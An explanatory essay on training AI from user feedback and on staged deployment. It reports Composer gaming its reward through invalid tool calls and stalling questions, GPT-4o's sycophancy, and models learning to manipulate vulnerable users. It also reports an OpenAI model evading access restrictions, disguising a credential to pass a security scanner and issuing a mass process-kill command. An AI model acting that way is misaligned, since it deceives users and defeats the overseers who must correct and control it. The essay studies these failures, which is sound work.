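The team tested the method on Composer 1.5 by giving different versions to different users (an A/B test). Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less often, and response times fell by 10.3%. The team published these figures without sample sizes or margins of error. If the percentages are relative changes and one reply in ten used to draw a complaint, 1,000 replies would now draw about 97 complaints instead of 100. The measures are probably close to what the training rewards, so the test can't show whether the code became more secure or easier to maintain.

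### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Composer also learned to exploit the reward. It reads files and runs commands by issuing tool calls in a fixed format, and Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a negative reward.

The mechanism is easy to reconstruct. Suppose success gets a reward of 1, failure gets −1, and Composer succeeds at a certain hard task 20% of the time. A genuine attempt then gets −0.6 on average, so training makes such attempts less likely. Training discarded broken calls instead of penalizing them, so they became a growing share of the model's responses. Cursor fixed this by including broken calls as negative examples. Jackson and colleagues don't explain how they noticed the problem.

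The second exploit was less obvious. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and Composer received no penalty for code it hadn't written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Such questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed, and the share of replies containing edits began to fall steeply. The team caught this through monitoring and changed the reward, which stabilized the editing rate.

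In both cases, Composer had found a response that the reward did not penalize and used it to avoid tasks with a negative expected score. Tab does the same by showing no suggestion, but Cursor chose Tab's reward values so that showing nothing has the higher expected reward only when the chance of acceptance is below 25%.

### Does each hack become a bug report?

Jackson and colleagues accept that real-time training gives a model more to exploit, because any step from data collection to the reward formula could be flawed. But they argue that it also makes cheating harder to get away with. Each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report" because real users are trying to get something done, whereas a model that cheats in a simulation simply gets a higher score.

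This is only partly true of their own examples. The learning rule rewarded both hacks, or at least did not penalize them, so more user data would have made them more common. The editing rate stopped falling because people were tracking it separately from the reward, recognized the problem and rewrote the formula. In the Atari experiments by Ibarz and colleagues, new labels corrected exploits without anyone having to diagnose them. Reactions from Composer's users could not do this for broken tool calls, because Cursor discarded those examples before training.

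The argument also assumes that the reward truly captures what users want, so that a higher reward means a better model. If it did, there would be no reward hacks to report. Live deployment does let staff find and fix problems quickly, since symptoms can appear within hours and a corrected reward can take effect in the next cycle. But this helps only with problems that users complain about or that staff have thought to measure.

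Cursor also has a slower process in which people interpret the reactions first. AI Engineer's *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026), an account of a talk by Cursor's Lee Robinson, describes how the company sorts ratings and comments by the weakness they expose. The company uses these weaknesses and A/B tests to design new evaluations, rewards and harder training tasks.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

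Errors that users like are harder to catch than Composer's exploits, which got in users' way and gave them a reason to complain. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

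The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI initially judged that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, so they probably added to the sycophancy, but OpenAI did not separate their effect from that of the other changes.

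Before the release, the standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the positive user results, and later called that decision wrong. The A/B test was a weak check for sycophancy because it relied on users' approval, as the new reward did.

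The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. Staff monitored usage and feedback, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

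Users helped to expose the problem. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the model praised almost any idea and even supported delusions. But as at Cursor, the correction came from people who interpreted the evidence and overrode the training.

### Training on heart reactions

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar method at Meta, which used the heart emoji that people can attach to replies from the Meta AI chatbot. Only about one reply in 1,000 receives a heart. The team trained a reward model on a million past examples to predict which replies would get one, then trained language models on a mixture of this score and separate scores for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

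| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts per million replies | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 1,000 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | about 1,100 | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | about 1,280 | −16% | 2.8% |

The smaller increase in hearts is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%. The larger one is clear.

People often send a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one in the training data. The models trained on hearts became more cheerful, asked about half as many follow-up questions and tended to end conversations. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye in consecutive replies to a user who hadn't finished.

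The reward model was a frozen proxy for hearts, so it may have overrated premature goodbyes that real users would not reward. Fresh reactions could correct that error, but not a second one, which is that a heart doesn't always mean an answer was helpful. The reward model was good at predicting hearts. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in how many hearts users gave. But it gave low scores to some justified refusals, because people seldom send a heart when a chatbot turns them down. Filtering the data barely helped, so the team relied on the separate safety score to offset those low scores.

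### What approval leaves out

A user's reaction measures how the reply seemed to that user at the time. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, show that this can be far from how accurate the reply was. They gave the same language model different instructions and tested how well it kept to the truth when a simulated user repeatedly challenged its answers. The model was 81.9% accurate when told to be objective, 59.6% with no special instructions and 8.7% when told to be strongly sycophantic.

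Almost 400 people then each discussed policy questions or worked on emails with one version of the model. They found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than any other. A company that trained on these ratings would therefore favour the version that was right 9% of the time over the one that was right 82%. Users penalized disagreement, but they did not rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the one with no special instructions.

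Another experiment did find a preference for flattery. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. The title refers to users finding later interactions with other people more effortful and less satisfying, an effect that a rating at the end of a chat can't include.

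Users don't always notice harm when they rate an interaction. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed over 500,000 interactions that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated. Interactions that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Where there were signs that harm had already occurred, the ratings depended on whether users knew about it. Ratings were well below average when people had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it, but above average when people had come to believe something false.

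These ratings come only from people who chose to give one, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a different reply. Severe cases were rare, occurring in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations in a broader sample. A preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers showed less bias than the raw ratings. When Sharma and colleagues used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the rate of harmful answers did not change much.

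A reply may harm people who never see it. In some of the conversations, Claude called people in the user's life "toxic" or "narcissistic" and recommended what to do about the relationship. Those people had no chance to respond. Similarly, a programmer may accept a suggestion from Tab that exposes customers' data, and the reward doesn't reflect the customers' losses.

Average ratings can also hide harm to a small group. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of those users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating everyone else appropriately. If 2% of real users were vulnerable, a random check of 100 conversations would have a 13% chance of including none of them.

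Developers can also use later reactions, and after the GPT-4o episode OpenAI planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. But a long-term measure can have the same bias. The Decoder, summarizing a New York Times investigation, reports that the share of users who returned each day or week had become a key measure of ChatGPT's success. The investigation also identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. These cases don't establish that the chatbot caused the crises, but someone who depends on a chatbot in a crisis may return to it every day.

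Whether an edit stays in the code is a better signal than a thumbs-up, because programmers have a practical reason to remove code that doesn't work. But the feedback on Composer's edits usually arrives within an hour of the suggestion. If somebody discovers a security flaw in an edit six months later, Cursor will already have trained the model on that edit as a success.

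## Releasing AI systems in steps as a way to learn from errors

A security flaw that surfaces after six months comes too late for Cursor's five-hour training cycle, but the company can still patch the product, withdraw the model, or test the next model for the same flaw. AI developers call this slower process *iterative deployment*. They release a system, often to a small group first, watch for problems, fix them, and then widen access or release something more capable.

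In bandit terms, the agent is an institution and each release is a round. The option is a model and its safeguards, such as filters and monitoring. The feedback is incidents, complaints and whatever the monitoring picks up. The update may be a patch, a return to the previous version (a *rollback*) or a change to the next model. A company that overestimates a model's safety may find out once people use it, just as a bandit agent can discover that it has overestimated an option by choosing it.

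### Where the comparison with a bandit fails

A bandit agent may get thousands of rounds, but a company releases only a few major models a year, so it gets far less practice at making release decisions. Each release can still produce a lot of data. A fault that arises once in 10,000 conversations will occur about 100 times in the first million, though the company may not notice it.

Each release is also largely a new option, whereas UCB1's estimates improve because an option stays the same from one trial to the next. Experience with one model applies to its successor only as far as the two are alike, and the successor may differ in the respect that matters.

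Feedback on a released AI system is late and partial. In the basic bandit problem, the payout arrives before the next choice and includes everything that counts. After a release, people report some harms, overlook others and attribute some to the wrong cause. By the time a slowly developing harm appears, the company may have released two more models.

Companies also have no equivalent of UCB1's exploration bonus, because doubts about a model's safety are a reason to hold it back. This caution protects the public, but a company that withholds a harmless model gets no data that could reveal its mistake.

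Finally, unlike a company releasing an AI system, a bandit agent has no rivals. Suppose another week of testing would cost a company $10 million in lost business and has a 1% chance of catching a flaw that would do $2 billion of damage. The expected benefit to society is $20 million, twice the cost. But if the company would have to pay for only a tenth of the damage, its own expected benefit is $2 million, so it does better by releasing on time.

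### OpenAI's case for learning from each release

OpenAI explained its reasons for iterative deployment in a 2025 statement, quoted in the blog post *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. The company used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to arrive as a sudden jump from toy systems to world-changing ones. Developers who expect such a jump can only practise for it, so OpenAI treated even weak systems with great caution. For example, it held back its early language model GPT-2 because of concerns about malicious use. It now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and expects to make each system safe by learning from the one before. It also says that gradual release gives society time to adapt.

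The argument depends on the steps being small enough that one system's failures give warning of the next one's. A recent example both supports the policy and shows how this condition can fail. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work alone for very long periods. Staff used it under monitoring, and it misbehaved in ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed. In one case, it was told to share results only on an internal channel, but it spent an hour finding a way around the restrictions on outside access and then posted the results on a public site. Earlier models had given up at such restrictions, so their behavior gave little warning. In another case, it disguised a credential to get past a security scanner that had just blocked it.

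OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the incidents. It trained the model to retain its instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor that tracks each task from start to finish and can stop it. The company then restored limited access.

To check the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught many more bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. This is weaker evidence than a test on new situations, because OpenAI had designed the safeguards in response to these same incidents. The team that retested its classifier on the same X-rays had a similar problem. OpenAI also reported no serious evasion during several weeks of renewed use. This evidence doesn't come from the original incidents, but it covers only what OpenAI could detect.

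In one incident that OpenAI classed as low-severity, the model issued a command to shut down every process it had permission to stop on a machine, but the command timed out before it ran. People can learn from a near miss like this, but a bandit agent would have recorded a normal reward and learned nothing from it.

This release was internal, so the company found the problems while few people were exposed to them. OpenAI did not detect the sycophancy of its GPT-4o update in testing, and the public encountered it first, though OpenAI began rolling back the update within days.

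Developers can also get some of this feedback before release. AI Brief's *OpenAI details deployment simulation for model-risk forecasting* (2026) describes a method that estimates how a new model will behave after launch by running it on users' past conversations. The method helped OpenAI catch one kind of misbehaviour before release, and it made models less likely to identify the situation as a test. But the past conversations were with an older model, and users may ask a more capable one for things those conversations don't include.

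### A prescribing pilot in Utah

A small medical trial makes it easier to quantify what a staged release can show. Utah lets companies test AI products under temporary exemptions from state rules. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot there in which an AI prescribes topical treatments for mild to moderate acne. Adults answer a questionnaire and scan their faces with a phone, and the AI chooses from a list of preapproved treatments.

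The pilot has three stages. In the first, a physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. In the second, which runs to about the 500th patient, the AI prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards. In the third, physicians review only a sample. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes this sample review as weekly. Lund (2026), in *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'*, quotes a company post that gives the sample as 10% of prescriptions each month, plus every case with a side effect or a referral to a physician. To move up a stage, the AI needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

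Suppose that no patient comes to harm in *n* independent cases. If the true rate of harm is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record. Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p* when *p* is small, the answer is

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

By the *rule of three*, a clean record for 100 patients rules out rates of harm above about 3%, and one for 500 patients rules out rates above about 0.6%. A rate of 0.5% would still be possible, and would harm 500 of the next 100,000 patients. That may be tolerable if the harm is a rash from an acne cream, but not if it is a fatal reaction, for which the same stages would be far too short.

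The limit depends on the number of cases in a stage. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which runs the programme, has another pilot with stages of 250 and 1,000 cases, for which the limits would be about 1.2% and 0.3%.

The 3% figure is too generous for Nolla's AI. A physician who rejects a bad prescription prevents the harm, so a clean record in the first stage shows only that the AI and the physician are safe together. The AI acts alone only from the 101st patient. If the second stage ends with the 500th patient, it covers 400 patients and the limit is 0.75%. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* describes the second stage as about 500 further patients, which would bring the limit back to 0.6%.

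The rule also assumes that someone notices and reports every harm. If only half are reported, both limits double. Patients in the pilot have weekly check-ins, which should help, but the state relies largely on monthly reports from the company.

### What agreement with physicians can show

Disagreements between the AI and the physicians are more common than injuries, so they provide information sooner. An AI that physicians would agree with 90% of the time in the long run has a 6% chance of reaching 95 agreements in the first 100 cases. But a system that meets the standard can fail the test too. Nolla reports agreement of just over 96% in earlier cases, and a system with a true rate of 96% would miss the target about one time in five.

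Physicians can agree with an AI and still be wrong, especially if they rely on the information it collected. In a Utah pilot that began in January 2026, an AI from Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that in the first five months, physicians reviewing the information the AI had gathered agreed with 91% of the renewals it proposed and wanted more information in the other 9%. If the AI had failed to ask about a symptom, some physicians may not have realized that anything was missing.

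Doctronic's AI referred 28% of requests to a physician instead of proposing a renewal, and physicians considered 31% of those referrals overcautious. Such overcaution is easy to detect because a physician sees every referral. In the last stage of Nolla's pilot, physicians will still see every referred case but only a sample of the prescriptions that the AI issues alone. Mistakes that the AI makes with high confidence will therefore get the least review, whereas a bandit agent most often tests the actions it rates highest.

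Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) objects that human review becomes episodic instead of continuous in pilots of this kind. How much that matters depends on the number of patients. Suppose Nolla issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and one in 1,000 is wrong. A 10% sample would include a wrong prescription about once every ten months, nearly the length of the pilot. Patients could reveal the error much sooner by reporting side effects, but they might not if the treatment just doesn't work.

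A clean record is also evidence only about the system that produced it. TechTarget cites Michelle Mello of Stanford, who warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor changes a product after approval without facing the same scrutiny again. Nolla's chief medical adviser told KSL that he hopes to extend the service to patients as young as 13, and sees promise in treating urinary infections and influenza. Results from 500 adults with acne would give little evidence about younger patients or these other conditions.

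The state has at least reduced the incentive to cut corners. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), forbids the company to disclaim liability for physical harm in its terms of service, so Nolla can't use them to pass the cost of its errors on to patients. The office has also been slow to draw conclusions. About three months into the renewal pilot, it reported no serious safety incidents on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page but still called for more time, and physicians were still authorizing every request.

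### Problems that iteration may miss

Utah can run a trial like this because a mistake with an acne cream is usually visible, limited and reversible. John Wentworth's objection to iterative methods in AI safety concerns problems that lack these features. In most technical fields, engineers try a design, see what goes wrong and improve it. Wentworth (2022) argues in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* that if this works for AI, humanity will probably survive anyway, so people who want to reduce the risk of extinction should concentrate on the ways it could fail.

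The correction process can hide problems. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce error messages on a dashboard. The developers stop the software from reporting errors, so it fails silently and the customers are no better off. Wentworth regards RLHF as the same scheme, because it trains away the faults that people notice and favours the ones they overlook.

People may also not know what to look for. In another of his examples, an AI designs a cheap fusion generator that works exactly as promised, and its owner publishes the plans. Nobody thought to ask whether the design could easily be turned into a bomb, and more tests of the generator as a power source won't lead anyone to ask.

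Other harms appear too slowly for a staged release to catch. Leaded gasoline made engines run more smoothly, but its damage to people showed only after decades of widespread use. Nolla's first two stages can be as short as four and eight weeks.

Wentworth also mentions two dangers that were already widely discussed. AI capabilities might jump so suddenly that the first very powerful system has to be right on the first try. Or a system might behave well to deceive the people watching it, who would then learn nothing from its behaviour. Both dangers are especially serious if the resulting failure is a trap, a case that Christiano's low-stakes argument excludes.

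A record of safe releases is only weak evidence that the next one won't cause a catastrophe. By the same calculation as for the patients, 20 major releases without a catastrophe rule out only a risk above about 14% per release, and this assumes that all 20 models are equally dangerous. If each model is more capable than the last, the early releases are weaker evidence about the next one.

### Staged access, rollback and smaller failures

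The usual argument for staged release is that it lets developers keep the first failures small. For example, OpenAI staff encountered faults in the company's long-running model while access was limited. Staged release works less well for faults that appear in one conversation in a million, or only when many copies of a system interact. It also doesn't help much if a model detects that it is being tested and changes its behavior.

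Rolling back a model doesn't undo what it has already done. OpenAI quickly withdrew the results its model had posted publicly, but other people had already seen them, and six later record-setting entries on that benchmark credited the post. This did no harm because the results were a useful training method. If they had been confidential data, withdrawing them would have been just as ineffective.

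Small failures can warn of larger ones if they have the same cause. The monitor OpenAI built after its incidents checks for any attempt to get around a restriction, so it might also stop a more serious attempt. However, the model's evasion of the scanner was explicit in its reasoning and its comments to the user. A model that hid its intentions would have left much less evidence, so the episode only weakly counters Wentworth's worry about deception.

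His conclusion about where to concentrate effort is also open to question, because he assumes that safety work doesn't affect whether iteration succeeds. But OpenAI caught its model's behaviour because people had set up monitoring and were prepared to pause a useful system. With less monitoring, the same faults could have gone unnoticed until the model had many more users. The success of iteration is also a matter of degree. It depends on how quickly and accurately people detect problems, and safety work can improve both.

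Developers and regulators can measure part of this. Utah's physicians, for example, could receive some deliberately wrong prescriptions among the cases they review. If they caught only six out of ten, the state would know that errors were more common than the reviews suggested, and could adjust its limits. But the test covers only the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant, and people who had overlooked the bomb in the generator would not have thought to include it.
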